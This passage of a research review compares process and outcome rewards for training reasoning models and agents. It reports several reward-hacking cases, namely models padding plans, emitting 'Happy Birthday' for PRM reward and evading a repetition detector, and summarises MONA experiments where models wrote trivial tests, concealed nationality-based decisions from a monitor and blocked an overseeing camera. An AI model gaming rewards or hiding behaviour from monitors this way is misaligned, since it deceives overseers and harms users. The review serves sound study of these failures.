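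DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning problems without learned reward models, partly because of reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-AI also lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. Rewarding only the final answer avoids the exploits described here but does not prevent hidden errors.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the sum of future step rewards with the minimum. In their method, called PURE, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and every later step receives zero. To get this result without rewriting the training software, they multiply each step score rᵢ by a weight:

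weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / sum of exp(−rⱼ / T) over all steps j

When T is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the weighted sum nearly equals the minimum.

One of their training examples has nine steps, including three of planning, with the first mistake in the fifth. Their PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones. With ordinary summation, the three planning steps had values of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, so training would make them more likely even though the solution failed. With the minimum-based method, every step had a negative value, and the first mistake had the lowest, −0.32.

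Summing step scores failed quickly. By training step 25, the model had begun to write plans without carrying them out. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The minimum-based version kept improving for more than 200 steps, and its best saved model reached 49.3%. A model trained only on known answers reached 48.3%, but took about three times as many training steps to match the PRM-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500.

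Using the minimum delayed the exploitation but did not stop it. At about step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the PRM. They explain that their PRM reads a solution from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it can't penalise a missing solution. Tiwari and colleagues' model exploited the same gap.

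When Cheng and colleagues added rewards for matching the known answer on a tenth of the problems, about 800, training stayed stable and the average score across five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Most of this model's five-point lead over answer-only training comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. On the other four, its average lead is 0.6 points. Combining step and answer rewards also gave the best results with two other base models, beating answer-only training by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than five points.

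Models can also exploit answer rewards. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, and at training step 361 the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Training collapsed four steps later. The PRM did not flag the repetition because its training data had no examples of it. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that a repetition detector caught, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

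Cheng and colleagues' benchmark results cover only final answers. Their reward should discourage hidden errors, because one wrong step lowers the value of the whole solution up to that point. However, they did not check the traces behind right answers to see whether the reward had this effect.

### Rewarding progress

A reward can also resist padding if it depends on what each step changes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) sets each step's reward to the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching a right answer. Jia and colleagues later proved that this quantity, called the advantage function, is safe to use as a step reward.

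Let V₀ be the chance of success before the first step and Vₜ the chance after step t. Step t earns Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, and the rewards for n steps add up to:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

When each step is scored by how much it changes the chance of success, the intermediate values cancel in the total, which mathematicians call telescoping. Trivial true steps that leave the chance of success unchanged earn nothing, however many the model adds. Splitting a useful step into smaller ones doesn't help either, because the parts earn the same total as the original step.

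The cancellation works only if training does not discount later rewards. For example, if each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier, and a mistake in step 3 lowers the chance of success by 0.4, the penalty for the mistake is 0.4 × 0.9², or about 0.32. If the model writes five trivial steps before the mistake, the penalty falls to 0.4 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.19, so padding raises the total reward by postponing the penalty. Subtracting an average reward at every step would also break the cancellation, as it did with the global step reward.

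Even without discounting, the total is only as reliable as the final estimate, Vₙ. If a PRM supplies Vₙ, the model can raise its total by stopping at a point that looks promising or by writing text that the PRM scores too highly. Setting Vₙ to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one prevents this. But the total then ranks solutions to the same problem exactly as their final answers do, so a solution with a faulty step gets the same total as a sound one if both reach the right answer. The faulty step can still earn a negative reward if it makes success less likely.

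*Rewarding Progress* measures the chance of success with a "prover", a model other than the one in training. As with the completer in Monte Carlo labelling, the choice of prover matters because a wrong step would show no loss of progress if the prover repaired every mistake. When progress scores guided a search for solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with an ORM, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. These gains are in final-answer accuracy and efficiency, and don't show whether the right answers had sounder reasoning.

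### Paying for good reasoning only after a right answer

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to write computer programs and rewarded the reasoning only if the program worked. The reward has three parts:

R = format + outcome + (reasoning score, if outcome = 1)

The format part is 1 for a correctly laid-out response. The outcome part is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that scores the reasoning text as a whole, not step by step. This score counts only if the program passes every test, so a well-formatted wrong program earns 1 however good its reasoning sounds, while a well-formatted correct one earns at least 2.

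When the researchers removed the condition and added the three parts together, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the model's programs stopped improving. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than the strict condition.

With the condition in place, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% on programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the reward covered only format and outcome. For a mathematics model, the averages were 51.5% and 48.0%. The two versions of the mathematics model scored the same on MATH-500, and part of the gain came from solving just two more problems on AIME 2024.

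The method can penalize hidden errors that answer rewards miss. If all five solutions in a group reach the right answer but one has faulty reasoning, answer rewards alone provide no training signal. If the four sound solutions each have a reasoning score of 0.8 and the faulty one has 0.3, the faulty one gets an advantage of −2.

But it would get the same advantage if the scores were 0.80 and 0.79 and the only difference was style. When every answer in a group is right, the reasoning score is the only thing left to train on. This happens more often as the model improves, so the reward model gains influence. The condition keeps the model from giving up right answers for better-sounding reasoning, but the model can still learn to make the reasoning behind right answers sound better than it is.

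The reward model's accuracy therefore matters, and it was modest. On 219 pairs that people had checked, the reward model preferred the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report that training with it produced more thorough reasoning, and they give an example in which the trained model considers negative numbers. They did not count how many working programs had flawed reasoning before and after training, so the effect on hidden errors is unknown.

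### Checking the scorer's judgements

Another defence is to make the scorer more accurate by checking its judgements. Rahman and colleagues did this when preparing the training labels for their PRMs, using a 32-billion-parameter model that judged solutions without seeing the right answers. In one version, the model criticised its first judgement and then wrote a corrected one. In another, they had the model judge each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step.

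A PRM trained on single judgements, made without explanations, had an F1 of 63.9 on ProcessBench. Adding the self-criticism raised this to 65.8, and voting on each step raised it to 67.5. Voting uses more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that it is the better method for the same amount of computation. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single judgements.

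Showing the judge the right answer gave an F1 of 66.4, which is 1.1 points lower than voting without it. Rahman and colleagues explain that the known answer biases the judge towards accepting flawed steps when the final answer is right. Labels made this way would teach a PRM to overlook hidden errors. The difference is small, however, and the voting method also combined 16 judgements.

All this checking happened before reinforcement learning began, and the PRM did not change afterwards. A model in training could still find the PRM's remaining mistakes, as the three exploits show. Rahman and colleagues suggest updating the PRM along with the model, but did not test this.

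In one experiment, the reward changed with the model because it depended on whether a solution's answer matched the most common answer among 16 attempts. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when the reward used known answers. After 150 training steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

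## Training on written-out steps: when better steps do not give better answers

A model can't exploit a step scorer if its training doesn't use one. Developers can instead train a model to imitate finished reasoning traces, as DeepMind did with the human-written solutions in GSM8K. People usually assume that correct steps make better examples. Researchers at Arizona State University tested this by training models on correct traces and on deliberately wrong ones. They chose tasks where a program can check every step, so their counts of faulty traces don't depend on a judge.

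### Correct and swapped maze searches

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, reduced to about 380 million parameters, but were trained from scratch, only on mazes.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell as f = g + h, where g is the number of moves taken to reach the cell and h is its distance from the goal, ignoring walls. It keeps a list of cells to examine and picks the one with the lowest score next. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the neighbouring cells (1, 4) and (0, 3) score 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 4 = 5, so A* examines (1, 4) first. The trace records each cell that A* adds to its list or finishes examining, along with the cell's g and h.

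A program checks a model's trace by replaying it, and rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or finishing a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace that doesn't reach the goal or that leads to a different path from the model's answer. Any legal path to the goal counts as a right answer, even if it isn't the shortest.

Some models trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its own A* trace and a correct path. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with a valid trace from a different maze. Another model trained only on the paths, without traces. There were two kinds of maze, one without loops and one with randomly scattered walls.

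The table shows results on 1,000 new mazes of the kind each model trained on. The last two columns give shares of all mazes, calculated from the published rates.

| Mazes | Training | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) | Hidden errors (%) | Sound solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Paths only | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| No loops | Correct traces | 20.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 78.1 |
| No loops | Swapped traces | 16.7 | 100 | 83.3 | 0 |
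| No loops | Correct traces, then GRPO | 10.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 88.0 |
| Scattered walls | Correct traces | 43.8 | 18.9 | 10.6 | 45.6 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped traces | 10.9 | 100 | 89.1 | 0 |
| Scattered walls | Correct traces, then GRPO | 10.9 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 38.7 |

On both kinds of maze, models trained on swapped traces gave more right answers than models trained on correct ones. But the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving, so all their right answers count as hidden errors. Correct traces taught models to write mostly valid steps, as a supporter of process supervision would want, but this didn't lead to more right answers.

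Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces improve accuracy for some reason other than their meaning. They also describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces, which is too strong for the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, where nearly 98% of the right answers came with a valid trace. The connection was weaker on longer searches in a separate experiment. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens had a trace error of 12.1% on new problems in that range. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2% of the paths, and 48.2% of those paths came with an invalid trace.

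The GRPO rows show the results of further training with reinforcement learning. On loop-free mazes, wrong answers and hidden errors both fell. On mazes with scattered walls, wrong answers fell from 43.8% to 10.9%, but hidden errors rose from 10.6% to 50.4%, and the share of sound solutions fell. One likely reason is that many of this model's right answers already had invalid traces, so rewarding right answers reinforced those traces. The check is strict, though, because a single illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, even if it doesn't affect the path.

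### Why an irrelevant trace might help

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one way to think about how a model could gain so much from writing a search of the wrong maze. A language model computes each token in a separate pass, and the text it has written so far carries information from one pass to the next. The paper argues that people should therefore treat reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, which need not match what the words mean in English. A trace could be useful to a model even if it reads as nonsense to a person.

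The maze experiments can't show whether this happened. Writing any long trace also gives a model more computation before it answers, and training on long traces gives it more text about mazes to learn from. Replacing the model's trace with a different one just before it answers would help separate these explanations. If the answers stayed the same, they would not depend on the particular trace.

Correct traces may also have a disadvantage, because a model that takes the path from its own search will repeat any mistake in that search. A model trained on swapped traces has to find the path some other way, since the trace doesn't contain it. This might explain why swapped traces had their largest advantage on mazes with scattered walls, where the model trained on correct traces had the least reliable searches.

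In another test, the researchers swapped some of the traces in a set of 50,000 loop-free mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share, but as they swapped more, accuracy rose again until it matched or exceeded the level reached with correct traces. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. The model may have done worse on a mixed set because it couldn't learn a single rule about whether to use the trace.

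### Questions split into two fixed steps

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) makes a similar comparison on reading comprehension questions, using pretrained language models. It splits every question into two steps. The model first names the type of question, then picks out the facts needed to answer it.

In one example, a list of facts gives the dates of Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies this as a "during" question and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has the same layout but gives the wrong question type and the wrong facts. All the training examples gave the right final answer.

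The table shows the percentage of right answers after each kind of training on three sets of questions. CoTempQA contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real Bing search queries, and bAbI contains short artificial reading puzzles.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
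| CoTempQA | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTempQA | Llama, 8 billion | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Llama, 1 billion | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI | Llama, 1 billion | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| bAbI | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Training on correct traces produced more right answers than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, so the results don't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant. The stronger finding is that training on correct traces produced fewer right answers than training without traces in five of the seven. Both exceptions are on MARCO, and the difference in the Llama model's case is only three questions in 1,000.

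Many right answers followed faulty traces. Bhambri and colleagues report that on bAbI, 71.5% of problems had a right answer with a wrong trace (a hidden error), and only 22.6% had a right answer with a correct trace. These shares add up to almost exactly the accuracy of the models trained on correct traces, so about three-quarters of those models' right answers were hidden errors, mostly because the models picked the wrong facts. The researchers report hidden-error rates of 25.7% for CoTempQA and 32.7% for MARCO.

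The reported counts of correct traces with wrong answers are harder to interpret. The figure for the Llama model on MARCO is 94.76%, which can't be a share of all problems because only 66.3% of that model's answers were wrong. A correct trace can still lead to a wrong answer, though, because the trace ends with a fact and the model has to work out the answer from it.

The small Llama model made a clear hidden error on the question about Hasratyan. After training on incorrect traces, it misidentified the question type and quoted a fact about a job in 1959, then correctly answered that Hasratyan had worked for the History Museum of Armenia. Nothing in the trace supports that answer, so the model must have found it in the original list.

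On CoTempQA, the same model still picked out the right fact in its traces 73.6% of the time after training on wrong facts, compared with 79.4% after training on right ones. The two versions may have had similar accuracy partly because their traces were often similar.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether right answers and correct traces were statistically independent, and found no significant connection. They conclude that the two are independent, but failing to detect a connection doesn't prove there is none. They ran the test only on models that had been trained on incorrect traces and had learned to give right answers after wrong steps.

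Their explanation is that the models learned the layout of the traces and ignored the content. They recommend choosing training traces for accuracy and producing explanations for users separately. In a survey of 100 people, participants found the correct two-step traces much easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's long ones. Yet training on DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the most correct answers for all but one model. Those traces also contain far more working, so this result doesn't mean that clear steps are harmful.

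### One-step error and free-running error

A model trained by imitation learns to predict the next step from the problem and the correct steps so far, a setup called teacher forcing. Its one-step error is how often it gets the next step wrong in this setup. In normal use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes, and its error there is called free-running error.

Suppose a task starts with 3, doubles it and then adds 5. If the model writes 7 for the first step, a one-step test corrects this to 6 before the next step, so the model can still get 11 and score one out of two. Without this correction, the model correctly adds 5 to 7, but its final answer of 12 is wrong.

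Small error rates at each step can add up to a high final error rate. If a solution has 20 independent steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 99% per step, it rises to about 82%. Getting all 20 steps right 90% of the time requires about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Errors in real steps are rarely independent, and they may be concentrated in a few hard problems. If a model makes no errors on 90% of problems but gets 20% of steps wrong on the rest, its average step error is 2%, yet it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. Accuracy can also fall as a solution gets longer, or when the model's own correct steps look different from the ones it saw in training. The final answer can still be right after a wrong step if the model repairs that step or never uses it.

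In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured both step errors and final-answer errors in the same small models. The models applied a series of operations, such as doubling, to a number from 0 to 30, with results wrapping around at 31. The study compared two model designs, one in which the layers share the same set of modules and one in which each layer has its own. It did not compare kinds of supervision, but the results are still useful here because they show whether fewer step errors lead to better final answers.

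With 64 training traces, sharing modules reduced one-step error by 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points, a statistically clear improvement in all ten pairs of models. Final answers did not clearly improve in any pair, with differences ranging from 0.19 points worse to 0.19 points better. With more training traces, the differences in final answers were larger, but whether sharing helped or hurt depended on the random starting point.

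At 64 traces, both designs were still close to guessing on the final answer, so errors compounding across steps may explain why final answers did not improve. If step accuracy rose from 40% to 46% on a hypothetical problem with eight independent steps, the chance of getting every step right would rise from about 0.07% to 0.20%, which would be hard to detect. The experiment therefore shows that a real gain in step accuracy can be too small to matter, but it does not show that step accuracy never matters.

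In the same paper, all nine models tested made almost no errors on eight-step problems after training on the full data. If each step had stayed as reliable, they should also have solved nearly all the 12-step problems, which were longer than any they had trained on. Instead, they got about 97% of them wrong, roughly what guessing would give.

### When lower step error makes the answer worse

Wang and colleagues also construct a calculation in which reducing the average step error increases the final error. It has three steps, each of which uses a number that the model has to estimate:

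S₁ = θ₁

S₂ = −½S₁ + θ₂

S₃ = −2S₂ + θ₃

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives S₃ = θ₁ − 2θ₂ + θ₃. The true values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are ½, −1 and ½, so the right answer is 3. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1. The average squared error per step is then 1. The second estimate's error counts double in the answer, so the expected squared error of the final answer is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

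Suppose the model replaces all three estimates with their average. This removes much of the random error and lowers the average squared error per step from 1 to about 0.83. But when the three numbers are equal, the final answer, θ₁ − 2θ₂ + θ₃, is always 0. The correct answer is 3, so the squared error of the final answer rises from 6 to 9.

The steps are better on average, but their remaining errors now combine in the way that most harms the answer. Wang and colleagues confirmed the calculation with 20,000 simulated runs. The case is artificial, and language models don't usually average the numbers in a problem. But it shows that an average step score doesn't distinguish mistakes that later steps will magnify from those that will cancel.

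### Training on the links between conclusions

An experiment with a different kind of training data gives evidence that correct steps can improve answers. In *DAIS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek models to write solutions to training problems and split most of them into two to five smaller questions. Each question became a separate training example that also included any earlier questions and their answers, so the model learned to draw each conclusion from the ones before it.

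For a problem about European privacy law, the questions cover the relevant facts, the rules that apply to them, and whether the described action complies. Another example contains only the original problem and its final answer. The main test uses the same format, so the trained model answers without writing the intermediate steps.

The researchers trained four Qwen models on about 1,000 problems from each of four benchmarks: two on European law, one on medicine (MedQA) and one on logic. Averaged over the models, this method's accuracy was 1.1 to 5.6 points higher than the best alternative's on every benchmark. On all four benchmarks, training on the same smaller questions without the earlier answers did 0.3 to 5.8 points worse than training on final answers alone, so adding correct intermediate answers was not enough to help.

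Wang and colleagues tested whether the links had to be right by keeping the format but replacing the earlier questions and answers with mismatched ones. They also trained models on examples matched in length to the linked ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the EU AI Act and medical benchmarks for models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Training data | AI Act, 7B | AI Act, 4B | MedQA, 7B | MedQA, 4B |
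|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 40.4 | 63.2 | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| Matched for length | 44.0 | 62.2 | 81.4 | 76.6 |
| Mismatched links | 40.0 | 56.8 | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| Correct links | 48.6 | 63.8 | 87.2 | 76.9 |

Training on correct links beat training on mismatched ones in all four cases, by 1.5 to 8.6 points. In three of the four, training on mismatched links was worse than training on final answers alone. This is the opposite of the maze result, where unrelated traces greatly improved accuracy.

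The gains are less certain for the smaller, 4B model. On the AI Act benchmark, the lead over final-answer training is 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test questions, and the paper's main table gives different accuracies for some of the same 4B results. The researchers ran each experiment three times, but for each benchmark they print the same standard deviation for every model trained by a given method. Those figures therefore can't show how much a particular model's results vary.

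The experiment also can't show whether the models reasoned more soundly, because they gave only final answers in the main test and left no traces to check. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the models carry out the linked steps internally.

### What the models may have learned from the structure

The maze and *DAIS* results differ partly because the training data were wrong in different ways. A swapped maze trace is still a valid search, with each step following from the one before, but it belongs to another maze. With the mismatched links in *DAIS*, the model has to give the right conclusion after seeing earlier conclusions that don't support it. In both experiments, then, the data worked better when the steps fitted together.

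The models also used the steps differently. The maze models wrote a trace before every answer, so the extra computation could help them even if the trace's content was irrelevant. The models trained on linked questions didn't write out those steps in the test, so the steps could help only through what the models had learned in training. Correct content probably matters more in that case. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in their tasks and in what the models knew beforehand.

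A consistent layout seems to explain some of the benefit when models write their steps, but it isn't always enough. The mismatched examples had the same layout as the correctly linked ones and still led to worse answers. The two-step reading traces also had a consistent layout, but training on them usually gave worse results than training on answers alone.

The severity of the mistakes could also matter. The swapped traces had nothing to do with the maze, and the incorrect traces in the reading task got both steps wrong. Bhambri and colleagues expect similar results from traces with only one wrong label or fact, but they did not test this. Developers are more likely to have training sets with mostly correct traces and some faulty ones. In the maze experiment, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, so the good results with fully swapped data do not justify leaving faulty traces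 in.

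## Step-level scoring for models that act

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as calling a tool, filling in a web form or editing a file. A wrong line in a mathematical solution does no harm once the model corrects it, but an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite such irreversible side effects in *AgentProcessBench* as a reason to check an agent's steps as well as its results.

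Hidden errors can do more harm when a model acts. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong date, cancels it for a fee and then books the right one. A check of the final booking would record a success, although the user has lost money.

Actions also need different labels from lines of algebra. An agent often has to explore to find the page that holds the information it needs. Fan and colleagues label a step +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, and correcting an earlier mistake gets +1. After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task.

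*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes examples from agents that operate a computer screen. One agent failed to turn on a browser's "Do Not Track" setting. The paper's method still gave it credit for opening the relevant settings pages, but none for declaring the task finished too early. Another agent misclicked but still succeeded. Scoring only the outcome would have given the misclick the same credit as the useful actions.

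### The argument about tampering

An agent may be able to influence the feedback that its training depends on. Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision removes the incentive to do this. Their argument has four parts:

1. Outcome-based training gives an action credit for what follows from it, including later ratings.
2. Some actions raise later ratings without improving the work. An assistant could, for example, steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.
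3. Under process supervision, an evaluator judges each action by itself, and the action's later effects do not change its reward.
4. An action that makes later feedback more favourable therefore earns nothing extra, and training does not favour it.

Suppose an assistant has two turns with a user. Honest help earns ratings of 0.8 and then 0.6. Flattery earns 0.5 in the first turn, but it makes the user so easy to please that the second turn earns 1.0. Training on the total rating favours flattery, by 1.5 to 1.4, whereas training on each turn's rating separately favours honest help in the first turn, by 0.8 to 0.5.

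The conclusion applies only to what training rewards. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that process feedback does not directly prevent actions that change users' preferences. An agent might also raise a step's reward by fooling the evaluator within that step.

A developer could instead keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering, but this works only for tampering that people can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want, and many harmless-looking decisions can have a large combined effect.

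A drawback of judging actions in advance is that the judge must know what a good action looks like without seeing its result. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a system can learn to lay out a computer chip from measurements of its area and power consumption, but supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. They suggest that experts, training and AI assistance could help evaluators, but these add to the expense.

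Scoring every step does not by itself satisfy the third part of the argument, because ordinary reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the rewards of later steps too. If an early action raises a later step's score, training reinforces the early action even though a judge scored both steps.

### Testing the argument with MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of the same name, which stops later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. For a task with T steps, and ignoring discounts, the credit for step i is:

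ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may predict the action's consequences but must not observe them. This rules out step labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on whether continuations reach the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval equals the future reward expected under perfect play. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. A real overseer's estimates would be less accurate, so these results show what the method can achieve in principle.

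The researchers built three environments in which cheating takes more than one step. Within each, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Overall, the MONA model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

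Each of the ten identical tests was correct, so a scorer looking for wrong steps had none to flag. The problem was what the tests left out, and the model benefited from that omission only in the next step.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, whereas comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

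Both models learned to avoid the monitor's penalty almost completely. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made much worse decisions, which shows that it was still using nationality. Its summaries had become more favourable or more sceptical depending on where the applicant came from. Changing the nationality made little difference to the MONA model.

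The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push in one box, after which a camera would see it and end the episode. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and score twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Training with MONA also stopped an agent that had always blocked the camera, so the method can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

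### What MONA gives up

The loan experiment gives the clearest measure of how much MONA lowers performance. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1.0 for a model that used it perfectly. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that.

The extra reward in this case came from discrimination, so nobody would want it. But an agent trained with MONA would also miss useful strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

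The quality of the approval affects how much performance MONA loses. In the grid experiment, adding noise to the approval made the MONA agent less reliable at the task. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored good performance without tampering, but optimising over too many steps brought the tampering back.

Tampering also returned when the approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. Training still gave approval at every step and ignored the rewards of later steps, but the approval itself now reflected later effects.

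The experiments support the tampering argument, but only in settings built to contain a multi-step trick. Both language-model environments had two steps. In the programming environment, the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion. The agents explored collusion but settled on the same bidding as under MONA, so the result was inconclusive.

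MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers can usually detect and correct cheating by those systems. They propose it for future systems whose plans people might not understand.

### How well models judge actions

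Step-level supervision of agents depends on judges that can recognise a bad action. Fan and colleagues tested whether judges can do this on 1,000 runs by five models, with human labels on 8,509 steps. The tasks were answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling software functions and handling customer requests under a company's rules. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

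Successful runs also contained bad steps. In the customer-service tasks, they averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8.0% were wrong or harmful, or about one per run. The paper does not report what share of runs contained bad steps, so it is unclear how many successful runs were free of errors. In the function-calling tasks, most steps in failed runs (64.3%) were good.

Averaging over steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest model in the study succeeded least often, yet had a relatively high share of good steps because it tended to abandon hard tasks early, which left it fewer chances to make further mistakes.

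Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The best labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first bad step, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of runs. The judges they examined in detail tended to label steps too favourably and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

Judges that labelled steps more accurately also tended to be better at predicting whether a run had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.814. This correlation is across judges, so it does not measure how much more likely runs with better steps were to succeed. General ability could explain why the same models did well at both tasks. Some judges with similar accuracy on outcomes differed markedly in their accuracy on steps, so testing one skill is not a reliable substitute for testing the other.

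Fan and colleagues then used the judgements to choose one of eight runs on each web-research task. When they used only the outcome judgements, they took the first run the judge predicted would succeed. When they also used the step judgements, they kept the runs predicted to succeed and used the step judgements to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of chosen runs that succeeded.

| Judge | Outcome only | Share of good steps only | Outcome, then steps |
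|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

(The paper's table calls these models generators, but another table gives the same figures for three of them as step evaluators.)

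Adding the step judgements improved on the outcome alone in all five rows. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the gains three, eight, one, four and one task. Majority voting scored 49.1%, and with two of the judges the combined method did no better. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks, so a better judge could raise the scores considerably.

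Choosing among eight finished runs suits web research, which mostly leaves the world unchanged, but not a task such as sending an email, because the agent would have sent eight emails before one run was chosen. For such tasks, either a judge has to assess each action before the agent carries it out, or the agent has to practise in a copy of the real system.

### Web agents that never submit the form

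Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how step rewards can go wrong for web agents. Completing a form has obvious stages, such as filling in the fields, reaching the review page and submitting. If filling in each field earns a reward by itself, an agent can learn to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form.

One remedy is to reward the steps only if the agent completes the task, much as *ReCode* rewarded good reasoning only when the program worked. An agent that stops at the review page then gets no reward for its earlier steps. But Verma warns that this fails when success is rare. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group end without a submission, an attempt that filled in four fields correctly scores zero, the same as one that did nothing.

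Verma therefore recommends dividing the rewards by when they apply. Rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for unsafe or repeated actions always apply. Rewards for progress require a check that the right values are in the form, since a click alone is weak evidence of progress. Efficiency bonuses depend on success or verified progress. Verma explains a likely failure and offers design advice, but gives no figures comparing the schemes on web forms.

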